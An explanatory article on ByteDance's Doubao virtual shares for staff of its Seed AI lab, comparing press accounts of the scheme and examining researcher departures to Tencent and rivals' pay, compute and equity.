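# ByteDance's special stock options for its Seed AI staff

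## What are ByteDance, Seed and employee stock options?

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was offering staff of its AI lab, Seed, stock tied only to the company's AI business. It offered the units to Seed employees around the world at $13 each, up from about $10 at the end of 2025. Inside the company the units are called Doubao shares, after ByteDance's chatbot. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ByteDance* (2026), a retelling in the Greek business press, ByteDance had never issued stock linked to a single business unit. It wanted to stop competitors from hiring away its researchers. One competitor, the Chinese internet group Tencent, had already recruited senior people from the lab.

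### The company behind the lab

ByteDance is a private company based in Beijing. Its shares are not listed on any stock exchange, so outsiders learn about its finances mostly from leaks and occasional statements by executives. It makes money from Douyin, the short-video app for mainland China, and TikTok, the version for the rest of the world. Both sell advertising and have become large shopping platforms. Cheng reported in *ByteDance's global e-commerce push lifts revenue as AI costs mount* that revenue grew by nearly 50% abroad and roughly 20% at home in 2025. The value of goods sold through TikTok Shop rose by nearly 70%.

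ByteDance's profit is less clear. In December 2025 Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) put net income for the first three quarters at about $40 billion. Four months later Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) put the fall in net profit for the whole year at more than 70%. Both figures can be correct only if the second includes large charges that the first left out, or if such charges came in the fourth quarter. Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin, said the drop came mainly from changes in preferred stock and option costs, which did not reflect how the business was running. He also acknowledged that operating margins had slipped in the second half of the year because Douyin's e-commerce was growing more slowly and new businesses were costing more, according to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*.

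AI is the most expensive of those new businesses. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) put the AI budget for 2026 at nearly 160 billion yuan, or $23 billion, with more than half of it for chips. About 5 billion yuan, or about 3% of the total, was for recruiting AI specialists and research and development. The article put the whole group's valuation at $550 billion, higher than that of any listed Chinese internet company.

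These proportions matter to a Seed researcher whose pay includes ordinary ByteDance options, the company's usual equity award, because the value of those options depends on the whole group. A bad year for online shopping can offset a good year for the lab's models, and vice versa.

### Seed and its neighbours

Three parts of ByteDance turn AI research into products, and press reports often conflate them. Seed develops the models. Flow builds applications on top of them, mainly the Doubao chatbot, which had 227 million monthly users by December 2025. Volcano Engine, the cloud business, sells other companies access to the models.

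In July 2026 ByteDance merged the product team of Feishu, its workplace software, with Doubao's, according to TechNode's *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams* (2026). Feishu's marketing and sales staff joined Volcano Engine's in a new organisation that sells both models and software to businesses. Seed was not part of the merger, but the change matters for its stock because the people who bring in the AI revenue mostly work outside the lab.

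Sources agree that Seed dates from 2023 but differ on when that year it began. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure* places the founding early in the year, after the success of ChatGPT. Cheng writes in *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* that Seed and Flow became top-level units at the end of the year. The Seed team may have existed before it became a top-level unit.

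Seed's first head was Zhu Wenjia, a long-serving ByteDance manager. In February 2025 the company hired Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google and worked on its Gemini models, to lead foundational research. Wu reported directly to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, and since October 2025 Zhu has reported to Wu. The lab has sites in China, Singapore and the United States. It develops the language models behind Doubao, the video generator Seedance and the image generator Seedream, and runs research groups on robotics and protein structure.

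Seed already had unusual pay arrangements before Doubao shares were publicly known. Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development*, which draws on the Chinese outlet LatePost, described Seed and Flow as separate from the existing business units and exempt from their usual rules on pay and evaluation. Giving Seed its own stock extended this separate treatment.

It is unclear how many people work at Seed. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) put the total at about 1,000 in December 2026, in *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*. Tech Buzz China (2026) gave around 1,500 in a June profile of Wu. Retellings of the Financial Times article give about 2,000.

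Leiphone's number covers the whole research team, including people who work on training systems, data processing and the cost of running models, as well as those who design the models. No outlet has published a breakdown that would reconcile it with the higher figures. One plausible explanation is that the higher figures include data staff, who buy, clean and grade the material used to train models. Cheng reported that more than 1,000 people across ByteDance helped evaluate model data for Seedance alone, and that each algorithm engineer often had more than ten data workers in support. Including even a fraction of these workers would make the total far larger than a count of researchers.

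In June 2026, ByteDance also began gathering its AI data teams into a separate unit of about 1,000 people. The teams that Cheng names as the unit's sources came largely from outside Seed, so the unit's headcount can't simply be subtracted from the 2,000. The evidence supports only a range of 1,000 to 2,000 people, and for this reason alone, any estimate of the average award per person can be off by a factor of two.

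### Options, vesting and virtual shares

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, called the grant price. The employee gains the difference if the share is later worth more than the grant price, and can choose not to buy if it is worth less. The option therefore pays max(P − K, 0), where P is the later share price and K is the grant price.

A hypothetical company has shares worth $20 each. It gives one employee a full share for free and another an option with a grant price of $20.

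| Later share price | The full share pays | The option pays |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | $12 | $0 |
| $20 | $20 | $0 |
| $30 | $30 | $10 |
| $40 | $40 | $20 |

The full share keeps some value even after a bad year, while the option pays nothing unless the price rises. Once it does, the option's payoff grows by a larger percentage than the share price. Between the last two rows, for example, the share price goes up by a third and the option's payoff doubles. Because one option is worth less than one share, a company can grant more options than shares for the same cost. A low grant price is attractive because each dollar off it gives the employee a dollar more, provided that the later price ends up above the grant price.

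Companies rarely give employees a whole award at once. Instead, it vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule, usually on condition that they stay. For example, if an employee receives 1,200 options that vest in equal quarterly parts over four years, 75 vest each quarter. Someone who resigns after eighteen months keeps 450 and forfeits the unvested 750. Employers rely on this unvested balance to retain people, since a rival has to make up for it. If the options vested over three years, 100 would vest each quarter, and the same person would keep 600 and forfeit 600. Faster vesting makes an award worth more to the employee but less effective at retaining them.

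How often an award vests also affects how much an employee loses by leaving. ByteDance moved from yearly to quarterly vesting in January 2024, according to TechNode's *ByteDance accelerates vesting schedule to quarterly for staff* (2024). Someone who leaves in the eleventh month of a yearly schedule gets nothing for that year, while quarterly vesting limits this loss to three months' worth.

Seed is a department of ByteDance and has no shares of its own to give. A company can instead issue virtual shares, also called phantom stock, which are contracts that promise employees money based on the stated value of a unit. The holder owns no part of the business and has no vote. *消息称字节Seed豆包股价格升至14.85美元* (2026), from the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), described ByteDance's scheme as a virtual-share plan that Seed began in October 2025, with a buyback arrangement like the one for ByteDance options.

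The payout on a virtual share depends on the contract, which can promise the full value of a unit or only the rise since the grant. At $30 in the table above, the first pays $30 and the second pays $10. Reports on Doubao shares have used "share" and "option" almost interchangeably, so readers can infer little from the label alone about what an employee will receive.

### Why an unlisted company buys back its own shares

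Employees of a listed company can sell vested shares on the exchange on any trading day. ByteDance is not listed, and it has said since 2021 that it has no imminent plans to list. Without another way to sell, an engineer there could hold stock worth millions on paper but be unable to turn it into cash.

ByteDance buys back shares from eligible holders, who choose whether to sell at the price the company sets. It has run these buybacks twice a year since 2017, for both current and former staff, according to Investor.bg, a Bulgarian business site that retold a November 2023 Reuters report. People who resign therefore do not necessarily lose the chance to turn vested shares into cash, so what they give up by leaving is mainly their unvested balance.

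The arrangement gives ByteDance a good deal of power, because it is the main buyer and also sets the price. The price can fall. The round in late 2023, at $160 a share, valued the group at $223.5 billion, about a quarter less than the $300 billion of a year earlier. An employee who disliked the offer could wait for the next round, without knowing whether it would be better. Holders of virtual shares depend on the company even more, because a virtual share is worth only what the contract obliges ByteDance to pay, while an ordinary share would become tradable if the company ever listed.

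### The pay letter of December 2025

ByteDance introduced Doubao shares during a general rise in pay. In an internal email reported on 19 December 2025, it told employees worldwide that it would increase its annual bonus pool for 2025 by 35%, increase spending on salary adjustments by 150%, and raise the minimum and maximum total pay at every job level. The company said it aimed for pay "leading among top-tier peers" in all its markets. *ByteDance Lifts 2025 Bonus Pool by 35%* (Lv, 2025) notes that the company had not used this phrase in internal messages before.

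The 35% covers performance-based stock options as well as cash, so it does not measure how much more cash anyone received. The 150% is growth in the budget for raises, which includes the social insurance and housing contributions that rise with salaries. For example, a company that budgeted 100 million yuan for raises one year and 250 million the next would have increased that budget by 150%, but its average salary might have risen by only a few percent.

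The mix of pay changed along with the amount. Storyboard18's *TikTok plans bigger pay hikes and cash bonuses for top performers*, citing Business Insider's account of the memo to TikTok staff, reported that bonuses would be paid more in cash and less in shares. Employees had worried about the value of their equity, and TikTok was about to hand parts of its American operations to a partnership with outside investors. ByteDance also cut the vesting period for share awards from four years to three.

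It is unclear whether the shorter period applies to Seed. In April 2026 Li Liang denied a rumour that the lab had hired a researcher for nearly 100 million yuan a year. He wrote that its technical staff receive cash, ByteDance options and Doubao options, and that the options vest in full over four years, as reported in etnet 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】抖音否認前DeepSeek研究員以年薪近億元加入字節* (2026). Both statements could be true if the three-year term covers only some awards, such as those that come with the annual bonus, but neither report includes that detail.

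Employees may have received as much equity as before, or more, despite the move towards cash. A smaller part of a larger bonus pool can be worth more, and Lv reported that the email also promised stronger stock option incentives. Two months earlier, Seed had begun giving its staff an additional form of equity that depended only on the AI business.

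## What did the Financial Times report, and what do other accounts say?

That equity was about seven months old when it drew attention outside China. The Financial Times' *ByteDance offers AI team special stock to fend off poaching* (2026) appeared on 26 May, and outlets in several languages retold it within a day. Many of the details in circulation come from these retellings. They agree on the main facts, but their translations of the statement that staff had the option to buy the shares describe different kinds of award. A source told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that there was no formal purchase scheme. Some English-language pages also confused the story with an older one about monthly grants and gave amounts that cannot be right.

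### The article and its retellings

The fullest retelling of the Financial Times article is on ot.gr, the website of the Greek business publication Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. vc.ru, a Russian business site, adds that the article relied on four people familiar with the incentive programme's terms, and that ByteDance and Tencent declined to comment. Benzinga's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Is Reportedly Offering AI Staff A Sweet Deal* (2026) says ByteDance did not immediately reply to Benzinga's own request.

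The central claim was that ByteDance offered the options at $13, nearly 30% above the price at the end of 2025. According to ot.gr, the rise reflected better models and faster growth in their sales through the cloud business. The article also raised the concern that such pay could divide the company.

The $13 price was close to the $13.08 that ByteDance had paid the month before to buy Doubao shares back from employees, 凤凰网 reported. Retellings that describe the stock as low-priced could therefore mislead readers into thinking that staff got a discount. ot.gr compares the stock with the valuations of rival Chinese AI labs, and the shares were cheap only if Seed deserved a valuation closer to theirs.

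The retellings are less clear about what kind of offer this was. Benzinga mentions both "unique stock options" and an option to buy stock, while vc.ru describes options on shares at $13 each. etnet's *【ＡＩ】字節跳動據報向Seed團隊提供特殊股票，以防止競爭對手挖角* (2026), from a Hong Kong news agency, describes a choice to subscribe for shares at $13. These could be different offers, because an employee who subscribes pays $13 a share now, while one who receives an option with a grant price of $13 pays nothing yet.

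Suppose one employee buys 1,000 units at $13 each and another receives free options to buy 1,000 units at that price. If the price rises to $17, both are $4,000 ahead. If it falls to $10, the buyer has lost $3,000 and the option holder has lost nothing. Employees would therefore risk their own money on Seed if the company sold them shares, but not if it gave them free options.

### The bonus account

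Jiemian's *ByteDance AI staff can opt to receive bonuses in "Doubao shares"* carried the National Business Daily account in English. After market talk that ByteDance had opened subscriptions that month for low-priced options at $13, one person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that there was no formal "subscription" mechanism, but that eligible Seed employees could choose to receive their year-end bonus in Doubao shares.

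In both accounts, Seed staff could choose whether to take Doubao shares, and the return on those shares would depend on the AI business without dilution from the rest of ByteDance. According to Jiemian's retelling, the newspaper's source did not dispute the $13 price either.

The two accounts conflict on how staff paid if the Financial Times meant an ordinary purchase. In a subscription, employees spend their own money, up to a limit the company sets, whereas employees who choose to take a bonus as shares put in no new money and can take only as many shares as the bonus covers. Someone with a $26,000 bonus could get at most 2,000 shares at $13, and someone without a bonus could get none. The accounts also differ on who could take part. Benzinga and ot.gr say the offer went to Seed employees worldwide, while Jiemian refers to "eligible employees" and gives no conditions.

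The accounts differ less in economic terms than they appear to. An employee who gives up $26,000 in cash for 2,000 shares has in effect bought them at $13 each, and a person familiar with the plan could reasonably have described this to a journalist as an option to buy. Translation may have made the accounts seem further apart. Etnet's retelling uses 認購, the usual Chinese term for subscribing to newly issued shares, and the newspaper's source denied that the plan involved a subscription.

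The bonus account is more likely to be right about the mechanism. In June, 凤凰网 also reported that Seed had announced in May that eligible staff could take their year-end bonus in Doubao shares instead of cash. That report came out after the newspaper's account and could have drawn on it, so it may not be independent confirmation. But it also covers the start of the scheme and the first buyback, so its writer had some other information. The Financial Times had four sources and the other newspaper had one, which is a good reason to trust the Financial Times on the price and purpose of the offer. It is a weaker reason to read "option to buy" literally, because the phrase could also describe a choice to take a bonus in shares.

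Neither version makes clear which year's bonus the choice covered. The year affects any estimate of how much money was involved, because ByteDance had enlarged its bonus pool for 2025 by 35%.

Li Liang said in April that Doubao shares were already a standard part of technical staff's pay. This was a third way to get the shares, and it required no choice. The bonus choice let people add to what they had.

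### When the scheme began

The Financial Times article reports that the units already had a price at the end of 2025, which is evidence that the scheme was not new in May. 凤凰网 gave October 2025 as the start date of a "Doubao long-term incentive plan", which it described as a pilot within Seed that ByteDance might later extend to other teams working closely with the Doubao models.

By April 2026, Chinese recruitment news openly mentioned the shares. On 1 April, Seed began recruiting about 100 people worldwide who were due to graduate in 2027. Huanqiu's *字节Seed启动大模型校招,全球招募100位2027届AI人才* (2026) reported that suitable graduates and outstanding interns could receive Doubao shares. It called them "virtual stock" and said ByteDance was the only leading Chinese internet company with such a scheme for AI researchers.

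The Huanqiu article reads much like a job advertisement, so its opinion that the grant price is a very good deal should carry little weight. But it does show that ByteDance was using the shares to attract new people nearly eight weeks before the Financial Times described them as a defence against poaching. The scheme can serve both purposes, but because it is also used for recruitment, it can't be judged only by how many people stay.

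The first buyback followed on 15 April and let holders cash in their shares at $13.08, or 90.51 yuan. 凤凰网 treats this as the first price that ByteDance officially announced, and The Standard's *ByteDance hikes Doubao virtual share price nearly 15pc to boost AI talent* (2026) gives the same figure. The earlier price of about $10 is less well supported, because it comes only from the people who spoke to the Financial Times.

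Li Liang made the statement about Seed's pay a day after the buyback, in response to a story by LatePost, a Chinese business outlet, about Guo Daya, a former researcher at the AI company DeepSeek who had joined Seed. LatePost had reported that Guo's package included Doubao shares and could bring him several hundred million yuan over four years, or nearly 100 million a year, if the share price kept rising. Li denied this, saying that the same pay structure applied to all of Seed's technical staff and that the options came with no special conditions, a point that Yicai Global (2026) also reported.

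Li then conceded part of LatePost's case, writing that some Seed staff might make several hundred million yuan over four years if the business did very well, according to etnet 經濟通. He and LatePost disagreed about whether to describe Guo's pay as a salary of 100 million yuan or a package that might reach that value, but neither disputed that Seed was paying people partly in Doubao shares. Li's post is the strongest single piece of evidence that the shares exist, because he is a named executive and the press accounts rely on anonymous sources.

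Staff therefore gained a new way to obtain the shares in May, seven months into the scheme. The claim that ByteDance had never before issued stock tied to one unit can still be true if "first" refers to the kind of stock rather than the month. The reports that repeat the claim all take it from the same article, so their agreement doesn't make it more likely to be true.

### The 90,000 to 130,000 options a month

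Some English-language pages gave an entirely different account of the May news. Particle.news' *ByteDance Rolls Out Monthly Stock Options to Hold Its Seed AI Team*, a summary on a news aggregator, says ByteDance announced that core technical staff at Seed would get between 90,000 and 130,000 stock options each month, vesting over 18 months. It dates this announcement to Tuesday, the day of the Financial Times article. But the news that day came from unnamed sources, and ByteDance had declined to comment.

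Miller (2026), in *ByteDance's Strategic Approach to Attracting and Retaining AI Talent*, also linked monthly grants to the story on 26 May, but dated the programme's start to September 2025. If that is correct, the grants began before the Doubao plan and are unrelated to the $13 offer. Eighteen monthly grants starting that September would run until February 2027, so they would still have been under way in May. This may be why the two stories were combined.

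The amounts are a bigger problem than the date. Staff may have received ordinary ByteDance options. ByteDance priced its shares at $200.41 in its autumn 2025 buyback, according to Particle.news' *ByteDance Plans Fall Employee Buyback Valuing Company Above $330 Billion*. Wallstreetcn's *字节上调期权价格 涨幅约5%* (2026) shows that the price stayed there until April 2026. At that price, 90,000 options granted to one person in one month would cover about $18 million of stock, and 130,000 would cover about $26 million.

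The options could be worth less than this, depending on the grant price, but the number of shares is impossible at any grant price. A valuation of $330 billion at $200.41 a share implies that ByteDance has about 1.65 billion shares. Someone who received 90,000 options a month for 18 months would hold options on 1.62 million of them. A thousand such people, the lowest estimate of Seed's size, would hold options on almost the entire company, and a hundred would hold options on about a tenth of it.

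The options may instead have been for units in Seed. Particle.news mentions an internal valuation of $5 billion for the awards, which would make little sense if they were options on the whole group. At about $10 a unit, 90,000 to 130,000 units would be worth $0.9 million to $1.3 million a month, or roughly 75 million to 108 million yuan a year. Unlike the first reading, this one is possible, but it would mean that ByteDance was routinely giving core staff about as much as the salary that Li denied it had recently paid any new recruit.

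The figures were most likely amounts in yuan. Translating "90,000 yuan in options" as "90,000 options" would produce exactly the English figure. At the exchange rate of the April buyback, 90,000 to 130,000 yuan a month is about $13,000 to $19,000. Over 18 months, each person would receive 1.6 million to 2.3 million yuan, or $234,000 to $338,000. This is a large retention award by most standards, but ByteDance could afford to give it to hundreds of engineers. If the company paid it in ordinary options and valued each at the full share price, a recipient would get 65 to 94 options a month.

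The yuan reading is inferred from the arithmetic and doesn't establish what form the award took. The September date suggests ordinary ByteDance options, because the Doubao plan started only in October, but the $5 billion valuation suggests a separate Seed award, perhaps an early version of the Doubao plan. In either case, the monthly figures don't show how many Doubao shares anyone received in May.

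### How firmly each claim stands

| Claim | Sources | How firmly established |
|---|---|---|
| Seed staff receive equity tied to the AI business | Li Liang, in etnet 經濟通 and Yicai Global; Financial Times | Firm. A named executive confirmed that Doubao options are part of their pay. |
| The price was about $13 in spring 2026 | ot.gr, 凤凰网, The Standard | Firm. The Chinese figure is $13.08. |
| The price was about $10 at the end of 2025 | ot.gr, vc.ru | Plausible, but both rely on the same article. |
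| This was ByteDance's first stock tied to one unit | ot.gr, etnet, Benzinga | Likely, though all three rely on the same article. |
| The scheme began in October 2025 | 凤凰网 | Likely. Other evidence supports a start before the end of the year, but the exact month rests on one report. |
| Staff could buy shares with their own money in May | etnet; denied in Jiemian | Doubtful. "Option to buy" may have meant the bonus choice. |
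| Eligible staff could take their year-end bonus in shares | Jiemian, 凤凰网 | Likely. The conditions for eligibility are unknown. |
| Monthly grants to Seed staff began in September 2025 | Miller | Plausible, but the type of award is unclear. |
| Each recipient got 90,000 to 130,000 options a month | Particle.news | Almost certainly wrong. The figures were probably amounts in yuan. |

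## Why were researchers leaving Seed, and what could rivals offer?

The Financial Times presented Doubao shares as a defence against poaching. By then, about 70 technical staff had left Seed in roughly a year, about 30 of them for Tencent. Those who left were a small part of the lab, but they included research leaders and specialists in its model-training systems. Tencent reportedly offered some ByteDance researchers double their salaries. Staff also had reasons to leave that had little to do with pay. Seed's groups worked poorly together, and its next large model ran into trouble in training in late 2025.

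### How many people left

GMT8 Press' *ByteSeed has seen another core member leave* (November 2025) reported that seven core members, all senior researchers, had left that year, and named three of them. Qiao Siyuan, from the language model team, went to Meta. Jiang Lu, who had been in charge of AI video, went to Apple. Tian Zhi, from the same visual research team as Jiang, had mentored recruits in Top Seed, the lab's programme for outstanding new PhDs.

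Some of these people had not stayed long. Jiang came to ByteDance in February 2024 from Google, where he had led research on the video generator VideoPoet. Qiao also came from Google. According to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance's Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025), he joined in early 2025, after Wu Yonghui had arrived to lead Seed, and left by November. If his equity vested evenly over four years, he gave up more than three quarters of it, so either Meta made up the loss or he was willing to accept it.

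In April 2026, KrASIA's *ByteDance's Seed team loses 70 staff* reported that about 70 technical employees had left over the past year, nearly 30 of them for Tencent. A DoNews headline of 10 April gave the same total. In May, etnet added that the leavers had gone to large Chinese internet companies, model developers and international technology groups. The figures are so similar that they probably come from a single source. The total of 70 can't be added to the seven core researchers, because the two periods overlap and some people may be in both counts.

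Seventy departures a year is 7% of a lab of 1,000 people and 3.5% of a lab of 2,000. If those rates held steady, the average stay would be about 14 or 29 years, and few technology companies keep staff nearly that long. The count probably missed many of those who left, although Seed may have been unusually good at keeping people. It seems to cover only technical staff who moved to other established employers, leaving out anyone who started a company, joined a university or lost their job. DoNews also mentioned more than 30 AI start-ups with ByteDance roots that had raised money, though many of their founders may never have worked at Seed.

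Even a low overall departure rate can do damage if the departures are concentrated. Suppose the 30 people who went to Tencent came from infrastructure and data groups with 200 members in total. Those groups would have lost 15% of their staff in a year, two to four times the rate for the whole lab. Losing senior people is also especially disruptive, because they know which approaches have already failed and colleagues may follow them. After the 2025 departures, existing managers such as Xiang Liang and Zhou Chang temporarily took on some of the work.

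Seed was also hiring from its rivals. According to 雷峰网, Zhou came from Alibaba in 2024, where he had been one of the technical leaders of the Qwen models. Guo Daya reportedly moved from DeepSeek, although Воробьева (2026), in *В Китае усилилась конкуренция за специалистов в сфере ИИ*, noted that ByteDance had not confirmed it. From late 2023 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, often met AI researchers in person, including doctoral students. In April 2026 Seed set out to recruit 100 graduates, who alone would outnumber the 70 people who had left. The lab was therefore probably not shrinking, but new graduates could not immediately do the work of people who had already trained large models.

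### Tencent's hiring drive

Tencent owns WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and is one of the world's largest games companies. In late 2025 it acknowledged that it trailed its competitors in developing large language models, ot.gr reported. On 26 January 2026 its founder, Pony Ma, told staff that the company had been slow to act and that its AI infrastructure was a weakness. *Tencent's Pony Ma Finally Throws Down the Gauntlet in AI Battlefield* (Sun, 2026) covers the speech and cites figures from the research firm QuestMobile showing that, in one week of December 2025, 155 million people used Doubao and fewer than 21 million used Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot.

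By then Tencent had begun to rebuild its AI operations. Its researchers, data and computing power had been spread across business groups such as WeChat, games and cloud services. At the end of 2025 it moved them into central departments, including new ones for AI infrastructure and AI data. On 17 December it announced that Yao Shunyu, a 28-year-old researcher from OpenAI, would be its chief AI scientist. Yao was known for his work on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser.

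The appointment gave Yao a good deal of authority. According to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026), he reports to Tencent's president as chief scientist and heads the departments for language models and AI infrastructure. He can therefore decide how a model should work and direct the engineers who build the systems to train it. At many companies, different managers make these decisions and have to negotiate with each other.

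Yao led the hiring campaign that recruited from Seed, according to ot.gr. Zhang Chi, who worked on infrastructure, was among those who moved, and so was Xiao Xuefeng, who had a senior role on the lab's platform for visual AI. In March, TechNode's *Tencent hires multiple core engineers from ByteDance's Seed AI team* (2026) listed among the recruits specialists in visual AI, infrastructure and reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts a task and learns from how its attempts are scored. Many of the recruits had skills that Tencent's new departments needed, so the company seems to have been filling specific gaps.

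The Information first reported Tencent's campaign to hire ByteDance's AI researchers. Ben's Bites' *in recent months, Tencent aggressively hired AI researchers from ByteDance* summarizes that article and mentions offers to double researchers' salaries. OODA Loop's *Chinese firms Bytedance and Tencent reportedly offer massive 150% pay increases* attributes a similar claim about senior staff to the South China Morning Post, which may have relied on the same reporting. None of these accounts gives an amount in yuan or the number of people who received such offers.

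It is also unclear whether "salary" here means cash or total pay, and the difference is large for someone with unvested equity. For example, an engineer might earn 2 million yuan a year in cash and, by leaving, forfeit 4.5 million yuan of equity that vests over the next three years. Doubling the cash salary would add 6 million yuan over that time, for a net gain of 1.5 million. If the unvested equity were worth 9 million, the same offer would leave the engineer 3 million worse off, and Tencent would have to add stock or a signing bonus.

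Figures for individuals are even less reliable. Chinese media speculated that Yao's package exceeded 100 million yuan (about $14 million), but Tencent called this a rumour, according to The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI*.

Tencent offered its recruits influence as well as money. Seeking Alpha's *Tencent said to have poached ByteDance's researchers to beef up AI talent* reports that Tencent demoted less experienced leaders and promised new people flexibility in their research and a chance to shape the team. Its model team needed to change because it had suffered from internal rivalry and wasted resources. Someone who left Seed for Tencent in the winter of 2025 could hope to have a say in how the lab worked, though it was no better organised than Seed.

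Tencent released a preview of Hy3 in April 2026, after spending about six months rebuilding and re-staffing the team. CIW's *Hy3 tops OpenRouter as Tencent's AI architecture starts to deliver* reports that by 12 May the model had processed 7.7 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use models from many companies. The runner-up, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had processed 5 trillion. But usage depends on price as well as quality, and Hy3 still trailed models from Moonshot and DeepSeek in coding and linguistic nuance, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q1 revenue miss heightens pressure for AI payoff*. The recruits from Seed were only part of the new team, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress was due to them.

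### Why infrastructure and data engineers were in demand

Competition was fiercest for engineers who worked on infrastructure and data labelling. ot.gr attributes this to the shortage of computing power, since these engineers help a company get more out of its chips. *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑* (郑, 2026) quotes Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, as writing in August 2026 that a company-wide lack of computing power had slowed the training of its models.

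A common approximation shows where the engineers come in. Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) that it uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The training time is then roughly

T = 6ND / (n × p × u × a)

where n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each, u is the fraction of that speed that goes into useful work while the system is running, and a is the fraction of the time that it is running. A company that can't buy more chips can't raise n, but its engineers can still improve most of the other terms.

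Seed's infrastructure team works on these terms. ByteDance Seed's *Infrastructures* lists research topics that include the stability of very large training clusters, "model flops utilization" (u in the formula), and fault tolerance, which raises a by letting training continue when a chip fails. The team also studies low-precision training, in which chips work with shorter numbers and can process more of them per second.

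A cluster of 10,000 chips with u at 30% and a at 80% does as much useful work as 2,400 perfectly used chips. If engineers raise u to 40% and a to 95%, it does as much as 3,800, or 58% more. To get the same improvement from hardware alone, the company would need more than 5,800 additional chips.

Data engineers instead reduce the work that training requires. If they can remove a quarter of the training text, made up of duplicates and errors, without making the model worse, training takes a quarter less time. Labelled examples, in which people have written or graded answers, matter more in the later stages, where a small amount of good material can change how a model behaves. Bad data can also ruin a long training run and waste the computing time used for it.

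Such improvements should have been worth more in total to ByteDance than to Tencent, because a 10% gain in efficiency saves more on a larger cluster. ByteDance's AI budget for 2026 was nearly 160 billion yuan, while Tencent had promised to invest more than 36 billion, according to The Business Times. The two figures may not cover the same costs, but the gap is wide. Tencent could still have had more to gain from each person it hired. Its founder had said its infrastructure was weak, and the first few experienced engineers can usually fix more in a poorly run system than one more engineer can in a good one.

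### Reasons other than pay

When Wu arrived from Google in early 2025, he spoke individually with more than 100 of Seed's core researchers. He found many talented people but poor cooperation between their groups, according to LatePost reporting retold by 雷峰网. Part of the cause was ByteDance's habit of letting several teams try different approaches to a problem and deciding later which to fund. This keeps options open while a technology is new, but it works less well for a large model, which needs data, algorithms and infrastructure from several teams at once. A fault in any one of these can delay the whole training run.

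In video generation, for example, Jiang's team worked on a model called Seaweed while AI Lab, ByteDance's older research department, worked on PixelDance with a different technical design. ByteDance gradually combined its video research, and Jiang left in 2025. There is no direct evidence that he left because of the merger, but combining parallel projects tends to leave too few for every project leader to keep one.

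Decisions could also be slow. Some teams had met only once every three months until Wu introduced monthly reports and core teams began talking roughly every two weeks. He also had groups share data and code internally. Some delays remained. Gu Quanquan, a researcher who left in June 2026, told LatePost's podcast that colleagues had proposed certain technical solutions months before Seed adopted them, after long discussion and testing.

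The evidence that jobs at Seed were too narrow is less direct. Until a reorganisation in August 2026, the people who prepared data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, worked in separate groups for text, code, vision and speech. Someone in one of these groups might have had little say over the model as a whole, and Tencent's promise of more influence would have appealed to them. But nobody has reported how many of the people who left felt this way.

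In the second half of 2025, as ByteDance scaled up the next Doubao model, training became unstable and at one point could barely continue. Several teams spent about three months changing the model's architecture and data, and Doubao 2.0 came out shortly before the Spring Festival in February 2026. A delay like this is discouraging for researchers whose reputation depends on the models they release. Solving the problem also gave those teams rare experience, which would have made them more attractive to a rival rebuilding its own training systems.

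Other evidence suggests that Seed could be a good place to work. In late 2025 Zeng Yan, a researcher in her twenties, proposed training a video model with at least 200 billion parameters. Some colleagues thought this too expensive and risky and preferred 100 billion, but Wu and Zhou backed her at a formal review, according to 36Kr's reporting in the same 雷峰网 article. Seedance 2.0 came out the following February and attracted wide attention. Staff elsewhere in ByteDance half-jokingly called their Seed colleagues "Seed爷", roughly "Seed lords", because of their pay, resources and looser assessments.

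The coverage of the moves to Meta, Apple and Tencent quotes none of the people who left, so we can only infer whether money or frustration mattered more. A researcher who is unhappy at work will also accept a smaller raise to leave. Tencent had similar problems. Cheng later reported in *Tencent's Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change* that Han Hu, who led Tencent's research on multimodal understanding under Yao, had handed in his resignation.

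### What rivals could pay with

Large listed companies such as Tencent and Alibaba can pay in stock that employees can sell without waiting for a buyback, but that stock had lost value in 2026. By mid-May, Tencent's market value had fallen 23% since the start of the year, according to The Business Times, and Alibaba's had fallen by less.

The specialist AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax did much better. Both went public in January 2026, and their valuations had multiplied by May. Most of that gain went to people who already held equity. A researcher who joined in May would normally receive shares at the May price and would profit only if the price kept rising. The listings may have influenced Seed's staff mainly by showing them what people in similar jobs had earned from equity in a company that did only AI.

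Moonshot and DeepSeek offered a third possibility, equity in an independent lab that was still unlisted. Its value depends on the lab's own progress, but employees can't turn it into cash until the company lists, finds a buyer or arranges a sale of staff shares. Few figures for individual awards at these two labs are public. Awards at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, which was also unlisted at the time, are better documented.

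DoNews' *豆包的下一步是拆分吗？* (2026), an opinion column that draws on press reports, describes an engineer who joined Anthropic in late 2024, when the company was worth about $18 billion, and received 60,000 options at a grant price of $13. After Anthropic's valuation rose to nearly $350 billion, the award was worth $18 million to $20 million, of which $4 million to $5 million had vested. The figures are second-hand but consistent with each other. They imply a gain of $300 to $333 per option, and about a quarter of the award had vested, as expected after one year of a four-year schedule.

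The engineer's grant price happens to match the price of a Doubao share in May 2026. The match doesn't show whether either was cheap, because a company can divide the same value into any number of shares.

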